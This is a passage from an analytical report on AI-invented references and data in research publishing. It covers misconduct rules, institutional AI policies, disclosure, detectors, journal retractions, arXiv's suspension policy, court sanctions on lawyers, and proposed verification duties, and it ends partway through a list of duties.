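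The choice makes little difference in the review and data cases, because reading the studies is the main work of a review and a scientist who reports measurements is expected to have them. The background case could be decided either way. The report contains two false references, but the author's conduct, leaving 2 of 60 sources unopened, is hardly a significant departure from how people write introductions.

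Some universities apply the idea of accepted practice more broadly than the federal rule does. Northwestern University's *Research Integrity in the Age of AI* defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification, plagiarism "or serious departures from accepted practices". At such a university, an author who habitually pasted in unchecked references might commit misconduct even if none of the references counted as data. The health rule leaves institutions free to deal with conduct outside the federal definition, but a finding on this basis would not be a federal one.

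### Policies that require checking and policies that assign responsibility

For *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research* (2025), Johri, Ganguly and colleagues searched in mid-2024 for public guidance on using AI in research at the 146 most research-intensive US universities and found it at 30. Two of the 30 disallowed AI in research, and the rest left the decision to the researcher. All 27 that discussed the output of AI tools warned that it could be inaccurate. They concluded that the guidance made individual researchers accountable for any lapse.

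The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) sampled 44 British universities. Only 12 had an AI policy or guidance specific to research, and at 27 the available guidance concentrated on teaching and student assessment.

A warning that output may be wrong does not oblige anyone to check it. Newer policies differ on this point.

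| Policy | Checking | Disclosure | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, notice of 2025 and reminders of 2026 | Researchers should review information and confirm that it is accurate | Describe how AI was used in applications, manuscripts and presentations | For AI use found after an award: referral to ORI, disallowed costs, suspension or termination |
| National Science Foundation, guide in force since December 2025 | Misconduct committed through an AI tool counts as misconduct | Encouraged in the project description | Misconduct proceedings |
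| University of Arizona | Researchers must verify all results | Mandatory, optional or unnecessary, depending on the use | Existing codes of professional conduct and academic integrity |
| Ohio State | Principal investigators must verify all AI-generated content, data and results | Required for approved uses | Referral to the compliance office, the sponsor or the college |
| Penn State | Researchers should check accuracy, completeness and relevance against the source material | Needed for some uses | Failure to disclose could lead to misconduct allegations |

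Arizona and Ohio State require checking, while NIH and Penn State advise it. The National Science Foundation's clause on tools assigns responsibility for a bad result but requires no particular precaution. The clause won't go out of date when the tools change, but it gives a committee no standard of care for judging the author's conduct.

Ohio State's guidelines make the principal investigator responsible for verifying an AI assistant's output. If a postdoc publishes numbers that an assistant made up, the principal investigator has breached the guidelines by not verifying them, even without knowing that anyone had used AI. This gives principal investigators a reason to ask whether their staff use AI, though the breach alone does not make them reckless under the health rule.

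NIH's position is less settled than the table suggests. The warning about fabricated citations that the University of Maine reproduces is in a formal notice, but the advice to confirm that information is accurate comes from a blog post titled "Helpful Reminders". An institution could argue that NIH has thereby made checking an accepted practice, and a respondent could reply that a reminder does not establish a practice. The institution would do better to rely on the professional norm that authors check their sources, which is much older than either document. In the same post, NIH wrote that it did not plan to raise concerns when researchers use AI "in accordance with responsible research practices", which reassures only researchers who already know what those practices are.

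The University of Arizona has the most specific instruction about records, which is to keep all chat logs. Ohio State's guidelines, updated in January 2026, have no such instruction, so a researcher there could delete every conversation and still follow them. Neither university explains how to verify a reference. Penn State's *Generative AI in Research* comes closer by telling researchers to check the source material, look for contradictions and make sure the work is reproducible.

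Policies can also misstate the rules they are meant to explain. Arizona warns that a proposal to the National Science Foundation may be flagged for misconduct if it does not explain its use of AI, but the Foundation only encourages proposers to describe it, in a sentence that Ohio State quotes. *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research*, a template from the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM), classes pasting in AI-generated text without citation as plagiarism and research misconduct. Ohio State calls undisclosed AI text "not an acceptable practice" but notes that it is usually not plagiarism, because plagiarism means taking another person's work. Ohio State is right about the federal definition. A college that adopted the template could punish uncited AI text under its own policy, but a committee would be wrong to treat the template as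 a guide to federal law.

### Why disclosure is not a safe harbour

ORI recommends that researchers disclose which generative AI tools they used and how they used them. According to Arizona's summary of the guidance, disclosure can help an author defend against an allegation but is not a complete defence.

Disclosing the use of AI addresses only the complaint that the author misled readers about the method. Suppose the author in the review case writes, "We used an AI assistant to identify studies." The statement is true, but 5 of the 100 studies do not exist, and readers will assume that the author looked at what the assistant found. To avoid misleading them, the author would have to write that the assistant supplied all 100 studies and that nobody had opened them. That would be honest, but no community of reviewers accepts that practice.

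A disclosure of AI use can also be evidence for either side. It suggests that the author had nothing to hide, which counts against intent. But it also proves that the author used the tool, and it is false if the author claims in it to have checked all the output but did not.

Disclosure rules can miss invented references, as Arizona's categories, which come from Resnik and Hosseini, show. Authors must disclose using AI to draft text, analyse data or extract data for a literature review, but disclosure is optional when they use it to find references, the use most likely to produce invented ones. An author in the background case who asked an assistant only for references could therefore comply without disclosing anything. Arizona points out that ORI's recommendation is broader and advises researchers to disclose when in doubt.

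Conversely, a researcher can break disclosure rules without fabricating anything. In September 2026 the president of Dartmouth College appointed a five-person committee to examine how the provost had used AI in his published writing. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had used AI to alter his writing meaningfully, in breach of at least one publication's rules. It also found that he had failed to disclose his AI use to a national newspaper whose policy required him to, and had not been forthcoming about it. It concluded that he had fallen short of three Dartmouth policies, including the code of ethical conduct. The review was not a disciplinary proceeding, and its main findings concern candour and publishers' rules. Under the health rule, such conduct would matter only as evidence of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

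### What an AI detector can prove

The Dartmouth committee reached its conclusions without using Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, or any other AI tool. ORI does not forbid detectors, but it does not want a score to be the only basis for a finding. It has not set a reliability threshold above which a score would be enough. Ankura describes a detector's result as a lead that investigators have to corroborate with research records, source materials and witnesses.

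Detectors make mistakes, but even a perfect one would not be enough, because it answers a different question. Suppose that AI wrote part of 30 percent of biomedical papers, that a detector identified every one of them and no others, and that all invented references were in those papers. The *Lancet* audit found invented references in one paper in 277 in early 2026. The chance that a flagged paper contains one would then be

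(1 ÷ 277) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percent. The audit probably missed many inventions, but if the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be only 12 percent, far below the "more likely than not" that a finding requires. The score would also reveal nothing about whether the author knew of the risk.

Software that looks up references is more useful than AI detectors. When it flags a title as nonexistent, a committee member can search for the title and confirm the result by hand. Nobody can confirm a detector's verdict on a paragraph this way, so investigators need drafts, logs or an admission. Penn State warns its researchers that there is no foolproof way to determine when someone used AI and that they cannot fully rely on AI checkers.

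### If hardly anyone checks

A respondent might defend an unchecked reference by showing that colleagues do not check theirs either. Suppose a survey found that 70 percent of biomedical researchers never look up the references an assistant gives them. The respondent could argue that skipping the check was normal and therefore not a departure from accepted practice, let alone a significant one.

The definition supports two replies. First, it refers to accepted codes and norms, which are standards that people endorse but often fail to meet. A researcher who skips the check would probably not admit it in the methods section. The Norwegian commission took this view when it rejected the professor's argument that academics do not check their co-authors' references. Second, the definition includes practices established by funders, which do not depend on how many people follow them. If NIH made its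 advice on checking a condition of its awards, the survey would matter much less for research that NIH funds.

Researchers' habits still matter, because norms can change for good reasons. Few scientists check a statistics program's results by hand, and this isn't considered careless because long experience has shown that the programs calculate correctly. Leaving references unchecked might one day be acceptable for the same reason, if assistants that choose only from verified records prove reliable enough. The committee should therefore ask whether researchers stopped checking because they had evidence that the tool was accurate or because checking was tedious.

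Widespread skipping of checks would weaken proof of recklessness more. Even if a committee decides that checking is still the norm, it is hard to show that an author who did what everyone in the department did was indifferent to a known risk, because the author may have taken their colleagues' behaviour as a sign that the risk was small.

Spector-Bagdady proposes that research communities set standards for the use of generative AI in advance, as requirements for which researchers are accountable. Committees would then not have to reconstruct a norm after something had gone wrong. But the tools change quickly. In *Embracing AI with integrity*, the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO) expects accepted practices for AI to take time to establish. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* reached a fourth version in October 2026, and its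 introduction now covers AI agents that plan and act with some autonomy. An allegation may concern a paper several years old, which a fair committee would have to judge by the standards in force when the author wrote it.

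## Retraction and other penalties that need no proof of intent

A journal can retract a paper without deciding whether its author was honest. An editor who learns that a paper cites works that do not exist has to judge whether readers can still rely on it, and that does not depend on what the author knew. Journals, publishers and the preprint server arXiv can therefore act in many cases where a misconduct committee could not. Some of them now penalise authors too.

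### What a retraction requires

Many journals follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for editors and publishers. The third version of its *Retraction guidelines*, issued in September 2025, states that the purpose of retraction is "to correct the literature and ensure its integrity ...". It describes retraction as a way to alert readers to articles whose findings they cannot rely on, whether because of honest error, naive mistakes or misconduct. A paper with a fatal mistake in its data should be retracted, as one with faked data would be, even if the scientist found the mistake themselves.

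An editor has two options milder than retraction. The criteria in the table come from Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, which summarises COPE's advice.

| Action | When an editor would use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that does not affect the conclusions and has no link to misconduct | The background case, in which two invented references do not affect the results |
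| Expression of concern | A serious and credible concern, but inconclusive evidence or an unfinished investigation | The data case, while the author looks for the original file |
| Retraction | Clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, misrepresented or fabricated, or that the author committed misconduct | The data case, once it is clear that the assistant made up the numbers |

That summary has no separate entry for invented references, so an editor has to fit them under a broader ground. The most obvious is unreliable findings. Another is misrepresentation, which according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* includes "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". An editor could also cite serious concerns about who is accountable for the research. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* notes that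 COPE now names citation manipulation too, but that ground fits badly because people usually manipulate citations to raise someone's citation count, and a reference to a nonexistent work doesn't raise the count of any real article.

Undisclosed AI use is potentially a very broad ground for retraction. Read literally, this ground would allow an editor to retract a sound paper because the author did not mention using a chatbot to polish two paragraphs. Retraction makes more sense when the undisclosed use misled readers about something that matters, such as where the data came from or who wrote the argument.

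COPE also lets editors retract a meta-analysis or systematic review if its conclusions rely on studies that other journals have since corrected or retracted. An invented study is an even worse basis for a conclusion than a retracted one, so the same reasoning should apply to the review with 5 invented studies. If its finding disappears without them, the journal should retract it. If the finding hardly changes, a correction could be enough, provided the authors can show that they read the other 95.

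The editor also does not have to wait for a university. COPE lists unfinished institutional investigations and uncooperative authors among the things that should not delay a retraction, Retraction Watch reports. Under the US health rule, a university's inquiry and investigation can take nine months even if the university meets both deadlines, and the federal review follows. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has exposed many flawed papers, welcomed the change but wanted COPE to tell editors more plainly that they can usually act alone. *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices* (2026) reports that COPE held a forum in June 2026 on what editors should do when someone questions the integrity of a paper's citations.

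### What publishers have done

By February 2026, publishers had acted on fewer than 2 percent of the papers that the *Lancet* audit flagged, or 56 at most. In most cases nobody had told them about the problem before the audit found it, and the newest papers were only weeks old, so their inaction on the rest does not mean they had refused.

MDPI, a large open-access publisher, reports in *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) that 23 percent of its retractions in 2025 were for ethical violations involving citations. Most of these retractions concerned citation manipulation, and some of the articles cited works that did not exist. MDPI lists AI as a possible cause.

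In cases that have attracted attention, the faulty references numbered 12 of 14 in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, 19 of 29 in an article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, and 18 of 76 in a paper in *PLOS ONE*. The explanations vary, and some cases remain unexplained.

In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an opinion piece in the journal about attacks on academic freedom. At least 9 of its 31 references cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Some attributed invented articles to real scholars. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the piece on November 12 and did not have to establish how the references got there. In its retraction notice, the publisher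 said it had asked the editors for details to verify the references and that their replies did not address its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a high school student's article on AI in medicine and gave a cause in its notice. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the journal found that the author had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references before submission. The retraction also involved manipulation of peer review, so the invented references were not the only reason for it.

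**An article on bowel surgery.** A hospital librarian looked up the 14 references in the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article and found that 12 did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch (2026) that the list had been submitted by mistake and that a brain injury had contributed to the oversight. The author then supplied a second list, which contained more nonexistent sources, and a third, which contained real ones. As with the sources that the Norwegian authors supplied after the accusation, a list of real works does not show that the author used them to write the article.

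The brain injury might matter a great deal to a misconduct committee, and Bonde's lawyer has made a similar argument in Denmark about illness. It is almost irrelevant to an editor, because readers are no better off if the author of an unreliable article was ill.

The retracted editorial also shows how the burden of proof differs from that in a misconduct case. A US institution has to prove that the respondent was at least reckless, so an unexplained reference will usually lead to no finding. A journal can in effect put the burden on the authors, by asking them to verify their references and retracting the paper if they fail. This is reasonable for a decision about a paper, since authors are supposed to know their own sources, but a university can learn very little about their state of mind from a retraction on that basis.

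Editors can also retract papers without blaming their authors. In May 2026 the British Educational Research Association, which runs several education journals, announced that its publisher, Wiley, had retracted or would soon retract 19 articles. Nine months earlier, the teacher and independent researcher Stephen Vainker had complained that many of the association's papers contained "AI slop". According to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* (2026), the official reason was a failure of peer review. Wiley did not need to prove that anyone had used AI. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs COPE, acknowledges that retracting papers in batches can affect authors who took no part in the manipulation. COPE therefore recommends offering these authors a fresh review before the notices appear.

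Some complaints lead to no action. Vainker told Wiley about a 2024 meta-analysis of gamification in education that cited three works he could not find, one of them supposedly published in the same journal. He also reported a paper with five such citations in another journal from the same association. Vainker (2026) writes in *The Committee on Publication Ethics* that Wiley declined to act on either paper and that he then complained to COPE. COPE replied that the journal's process met its expectations and that taking no action "falls within the scope of editorial decision making".

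This account comes from a campaigner who wants both papers retracted. He argues that the false references prove that AI generated the articles, but an author can use a chatbot to find references and write everything else themselves. Judging by their titles, the three false references in the meta-analysis were probably cited as background and were not among the studies whose results it pooled. Two are presented as earlier meta-analyses and the third as a study of search engines.

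Vainker also asked COPE the narrower question of whether due process could end without even a correction. That outcome is much harder to defend. Other scholars have cited the meta-analysis 449 times, a correction would take little effort, and the journal could have looked for one of the three works in its own archive. A reference to a work that does not exist is an error whatever its role in the paper, even though COPE's grounds for retraction leave room for judgement about that role.

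### Should every invented reference lead to retraction?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. They reasoned that authors accept responsibility for everything in a paper when they agree to be its authors, and that retraction might make other authors check more carefully. In a passage quoted by MedPage Today (2026), they also called a fabricated reference "consistent with research misconduct" and said journals should treat it as such.

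David Resnik disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on "the role the citation plays in supporting the results of the study". Topaz, who led the audit, also considers the reference's role. He would retract the urinary surgery article, which has 18 invented references, but thinks correction is more proportionate for one or two references incidental to the findings.

About 2,560 papers in the audit, or 91 percent, had only one or two invented references. Bauchner and Rivara would retract all of them. Topaz would correct most of them and retract mainly the remaining 250 or so, along with any paper whose conclusions depended on an invented source.

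Bauchner and Rivara's claim about misconduct is weak. A fabricated reference is "consistent with" misconduct in that misconduct could have produced it, but so could an unchecked chatbot. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, said that PLOS does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct includes "an element of intent" and institutions decide whether it occurred. In the United States recklessness is enough for a finding of misconduct, so "intent" is slightly too strong. But Hoch is right that a journal is badly placed to decide, because it cannot seize a laptop or a chat log, or compel anyone to give an interview. PLOS's *Corrections, Expressions of Concern, and Retractions* leaves all the options available and bases the choice on an assessment of the issues and of what the authors provide.

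Bauchner and Rivara do not need the claim about misconduct, since COPE's purpose for retraction is to protect readers. The better argument on their side is about trust. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, made it in Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*. It runs as follows:

1. Readers cannot check most of what a paper reports, such as how the authors handled the samples, so they have to trust the authors' care.
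2. Checking a reference is one of the easiest tasks in research.
3. Authors who skipped the easiest check may well have skipped harder ones.
4. Readers therefore cannot rely on the rest of the paper, even if its main conclusions do not depend on the invented reference.

Sanders concludes that retraction is right even when the invention was unintentional. The argument is strongest for a paper that rests only on the author's word and reading, like the bowel surgery article. It is weaker for a clinical trial with a public dataset and two false references in the introduction, which one person may have written in an afternoon while others spent three years collecting the data. Step 3 is a reasonable suspicion, but an editor can test it by asking for the data, the analysis code and copies of the other cited works. If the authors supply them and everything agrees, the suspicion was wrong. If they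 cannot, the journal has a stronger reason to retract than the false references alone.

Medical journal editors already take a similar approach to fraud, which is a more serious problem. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, editors cannot assume that a fraudulent author's earlier work is valid, but they may ask the author's institution to vouch for it. It would be odd to check a proven fraudster's other papers but retract a trial over two background references without checking the trial itself.

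Retraction can also harm readers. Doctors may stop using a sound result, and systematic reviewers may have to exclude it. Under COPE's previous guidance, from 2019, retraction was not usually appropriate if the main findings were still reliable and a correction could deal with the errors. According to Science Editor's summary, the new version still allows for small errors that do not affect the conclusions.

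Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks people exaggerate the harm of invented references. He told Grove that they are "so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature", and that citing a real work for something it does not claim is much worse. Mohammad Hosseini also considers real citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete the bigger problem. They are probably right about the comparison, but Miller is wrong that invented references are obvious, since they become obvious only when somebody looks them up. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) documents hallucinated citations that survived peer review at leading conferences, and the faulty references in the academic-freedom editorial got past three people who edit a journal.

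A rule based on the reference's role in the paper protects readers better than automatic retraction, but editors need time to apply it, and a journal can do nothing and call that editorial judgement. Automatic retraction would at least have settled Vainker's complaint. A compromise would be to require at least a correction for every reference confirmed as invented and let the editor choose between correction and retraction.

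### Rejection before publication

Publishers can avoid much of this difficulty by catching the references earlier. When a submission contains suspect references, Taylor & Francis returns it to its authors. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the publisher usually rejects a submission if such references make up more than a small part of the list or substantially affect the manuscript's integrity. Wiley's platform, which the British Educational Research Association uses, screens submissions automatically and alerts the editors, who may ask for corrections or reject the article.

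Journals and conferences can reject a paper without proof of fault, because nobody has a right to publication and journals reject honest papers every day. The penalty is mild because the author can correct the reference list and submit elsewhere, so it deters very little. An author who loses only a few weeks might reasonably leave the checking to the publisher's software.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

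arXiv has chosen a penalty that follows the author. On May 14, 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on social media what would happen to authors who submit unchecked AI output. The announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, begins with arXiv's code of conduct. The code makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for what is in it, even if a machine wrote it. When arXiv has "incontrovertible evidence" that authors left a language model's output unchecked, it concludes that it cannot trust anything in the paper and suspends the authors for a year.

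404 Media quotes Dietterich's examples of such evidence, which include hallucinated references and chatbot comments left in the text, such as an offer to change a summary. According to The Next Web, one offence is enough for a penalty, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been penalising breaches of its code but had only recently standardised the sanctions for AI, and that it was publicising them as a deterrent.

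Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained the procedure to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm identifies suspect papers, and readers can report others. A suspended author can ask for reinstatement after a year. In some cases arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. An author who writes one paper a year could therefore face restrictions for about four years.

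arXiv's rule is close to a negligence standard, because Dietterich's wording names a fault, failing to check, which arXiv infers from the invented reference. The difference is that one such reference can prove the negligence conclusively. The rule also resembles strict liability, which ignores the offender's state of mind, as with parking fines. arXiv doesn't consider whether authors meant to deceive or knew that chatbots invent references.

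The strength of the inference depends on the evidence. A leftover chatbot comment is nearly conclusive, because any author who had read the page would have deleted it. An invented reference is weaker evidence. The author may have checked it badly, for example by confirming only that the named researchers exist. They may also have copied it from a published paper whose author had used a chatbot, in which case they failed to check a source but did not fail to check a language model's output. A reference can also look invented when it is a garbled version of a real one, as in four of the six Norwegian examples. The word "incontrovertible" should exclude these cases, but it will do so only if moderators look for a real work behind the reference and take appeals seriously. Dietterich (2026) conceded in the thread that the detection methods and the moderators may be biased.

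Another of arXiv's examples may call for more than a suspension. Sigurðsson mentions comments in which the model tells the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. A paper that still contains this instruction probably also contains the model's placeholder numbers. Because this case involves data, the authors' institution should hear about it.

The rule is hardest to justify for co-authors. arXiv typically holds all of them jointly responsible if they consented to being listed. Suppose the postdoc who wrote the introduction used a chatbot and the statistician who wrote the methods section did not. The statistician's only fault would be trusting a colleague's references. The Norwegian commission found the professor in its case only somewhat negligent, but arXiv's announcement does not distinguish between degrees of negligence.

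A rough calculation suggests how often this might matter. If a senior scientist co-signed 30 papers a year, and each independently carried the one-in-277 risk that the *Lancet* audit measured for early 2026, the chance that at least one contained an invented reference would be

1 − (276 ÷ 277)³⁰ ≈ 0.10.

The rates in arXiv's fields may differ, and a supervisor can lower the risk by insisting on checked references. The penalty is presumably meant in part to encourage this. A suspension will make a previously inattentive supervisor pay attention.

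arXiv does make an exception for very large groups. Physics collaborations can have thousands of members, and arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to identify and sanction whoever posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv might still suspend that person. The exception is sensible, because most of the listed authors had no chance to check. But a middle author on a paper with 12 names may also have had little chance, and such an author gets no exception.

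In a University of Hong Kong case, a doctoral student and the corresponding author, who answers for a paper after publication, faced different consequences for an article with invented references. The journal's editor at first defended the article, but an investigation and a retraction followed. An institution can treat co-authors differently because it can find out who did what, while arXiv sees only the finished paper and the names on it.

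### The argument over harsher sanctions

arXiv's announcement set off an angry public argument about what an invented reference deserves. Miller compared it to driving three miles an hour over the limit, an offence that merits "a speeding ticket" and not "the death penalty". His critics called him a fraud, and one promised to complain to his employer.

Miller's main reason is that economics papers pass back and forth between several co-authors, which introduces errors, and that it is unreasonable to expect every author to check every citation or risk a ban. He adds that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. That also supports the other side, since such authors can pay an assistant to look up 40 titles, and busy authors need someone else's check more than idle ones do. His point about shared drafts is better, because a reference that one author deletes can reappear from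 another author's copy.

Miller's speeding comparison unintentionally suggests that strict rules are easiest to accept when the penalty is light and everyone knows the limit. Drivers can generally be fined for speeding whether or not they meant to, and few people object because the usual fine is small. A one-year ban from arXiv is a heavier penalty in fields such as physics and computer science, where arXiv is a main channel for circulating new work. It would hurt a doctoral student looking for a first job much more than a tenured professor.

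Vainker thinks that a one-year ban "should be an absolute minimum", because an invented reference shows that the author cites works without reading them. He and Sanders also see such references as a sign of something worse. Vainker argues that a language model probably wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise very hard to prove because AI detectors are unreliable. A ban imposed for that reason punishes authors for a larger offence on indirect evidence. Such evidence may be acceptable for screening, but it is a poor basis for a penalty, because the assumption will be false for some authors, who cannot easily disprove it.

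Grove mentions that a US appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs with invented cases. arXiv suspends authors for a year on a first offence, twice as long. However, a lawyer's suspension stops paid work, while authors suspended from arXiv can still publish in journals.

Sholto David, who has exposed altered images in many papers and generally wants institutions to do the punishing, said that arXiv's policy "seems reasonable at first glance" and that others could adopt it if it works. Enforcement may be the larger problem. Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026) that the ban was welcome but might be impossible to police at scale. Sigurðsson himself says that detection tools go out of date quickly as AI changes and authors react. If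 arXiv catches only a small share of offenders, it punishes those few to deter everyone else, which is an argument for a shorter suspension and more thorough screening.

In June 2026 Miller predicted that hallucinated references "won't be a thing in a few years, even months". Better tools do invent fewer references, but the rate of invented references in published papers was still rising in the last weeks of the *Lancet* audit, and those already published will remain unless someone corrects them.

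Some funders have started to treat retractions as grounds for a penalty. India's Anusandhan National Research Foundation will soon require grant applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years and the reasons for them, and the country's official ranking of universities will mark down institutions with many retractions. A chemist who retracted a paper because of a contaminated reagent would have to declare it, as would an author who invented data. Such rules undermine COPE's principle that retraction is not a punishment. Achal Agrawal, founder of India Research Watch, lobbied for the declaration. He admits such penalties may sometimes be unfair but thinks they are necessary while universities reward the number of publications.

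David objects that penalties for retractions discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. The same applies to individuals. An author who discovers two invented references in an old review can report them and risk having to make a declaration on every grant application for five years, or say nothing and probably face no consequences. Fewer authors will correct their errors if doing so brings the same penalty as being caught.

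The requirement to give reasons could reduce the unfairness, since a panel could disregard a retraction for honest error, but only if the retraction notice gives a reason. A panel would learn from the notice for the student's article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that the author used AI and did not check the references. It would learn from the notice for the academic-freedom editorial only that the authors had failed to satisfy the publisher.

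## A standard of due diligence

Retractions and suspensions come after a false reference has reached readers. A standard of due diligence would set out in advance what researchers must check when they use an AI assistant, and an editor or a committee could then ask whether the author had made those checks. US courts have long held lawyers to a similar duty, and since 2023 judges have applied it to lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot invented.

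### Reasonable inquiry before filing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a court paper certify that its claims have a proper basis, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule's drafters removed an older, subjective test in 1983. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the test is objective and that signers cannot delegate their personal responsibility. Business Guides planted small errors in its trade directories to catch copyists, and it accused a rival of copying ten such entries. A judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found no errors in nine of the entries. The publisher could have made the same calls, so its honest belief did not protect it from sanctions.

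Rule 11 is about what the signer did before filing. Casemine, a legal research service, describes a Fifth Circuit decision that faulted a trial judge for focusing on whether a complaint's allegations were false rather than whether the lawyer had a reasonable basis for them at the time. A lawyer who looked into the facts properly but turned out to be wrong has not broken the rule.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies this approach to generative AI. It is advisory and creates no new rules, as Echo Angel Studio's *When the Brief Cites a Case That Doesn't Exist* explains, but it sets out how lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, supervision and candour, apply to the new tools. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

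The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which Steven Schwartz cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, bases the penalty on bad faith, including "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. Judge Castel accepted that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool and wrote that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role" over accuracy. He still had to find bad faith because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, and in New York's federal courts that requires more than carelessness.

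Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca had signed a filing without reading any of the cases in it. According to Legal Dive, Castel distinguished an inattentive inquiry, which may be merely unreasonable, from signing after no inquiry, which he called "an act of subjective bad faith". A research standard could likewise distinguish authors who checked their sources badly, and were usually just careless, from authors who lied by signing a statement that they had checked sources they never opened.

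### Invented cases in 2026

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so", and that the court would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

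In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit considered the conduct of a lawyer who admitted using AI. Steven Howe, who had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI program from the company behind the legal database Westlaw. Howe then worked on the resulting draft for six hours. The court became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority the brief cited was real, but three of the quotations were not, and Howe had misdescribed two rulings. The court held that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use, including those from trusted providers, and that leaving staff to supervise AI output was not enough. It removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

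Other penalties have been much heavier. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes two Tennessee lawyers who cited more than 24 fake authorities and misrepresented a lower court's order. They had to pay over $100,000, according to Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who uncovered the false citations. The law firm Kegler Brown finds that appeals courts agree on the duty to verify AI output but differ on the consequences of a breach.

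These penalties have not stopped lawyers and litigants from filing invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions about them worldwide, about 90 percent of them from 2025, based on a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from judges looking harder, and many of the filings came from people without lawyers. Even so, the courts' experience is good evidence that a duty to check is easy to apply after an error, but not that it prevents errors.

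An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every citation in a brief, but nobody has that motive when a manuscript arrives at a journal. A standard for researchers therefore has to require checks before submission and a record of them that somebody else can inspect.

### Earlier calls for standards in research

Spector-Bagdady, who wants research communities to set requirements for generative AI in advance, compares three ways US law governs the same doctor. A doctor who gives a patient poor care is liable for malpractice only if the patient is harmed. A doctor who enrols the patient in a study and skips a required safeguard commits an offence even if nobody is hurt. A doctor who publishes false data commits misconduct only if they had a guilty state of mind, regardless of the harm the data caused.

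Spector-Bagdady's example of the third approach is the "Baltimore case", a dispute over a 1986 immunology paper. Investigators found disorganised records, the journal retracted the paper, and the authors were eventually cleared of misconduct. This outcome did not help the junior scientist who had spent a year trying to replicate the work. Spector-Bagdady would treat generative AI more like research on patients. If accepted practice is to disclose that AI made a figure, an author who does not should face a response, even if nobody can prove fabrication.

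The comparison with patients has limits. Research on people needs approval beforehand because a mistake can injure someone, and it would be absurd to have a committee approve reference lists. But Rule 11 shows that a duty can apply beforehand without requiring anyone's permission.

Resnik and Hosseini also urge institutions to set and enforce standards for citation. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI assisted research writing* (2026) describes a commentary by Northwestern and NIH researchers, who think checking AI output is the only way to make sure it is right. None of these proposals defines an adequate check.

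### Six duties

A workable standard would require authors to do the following:

1. Confirm that each source exists.
2. Confirm that it supports the claim and contains any words quoted from it.
3. Trace every reported number to a record made outside the model.
4. Keep the logs of their work with the assistant.
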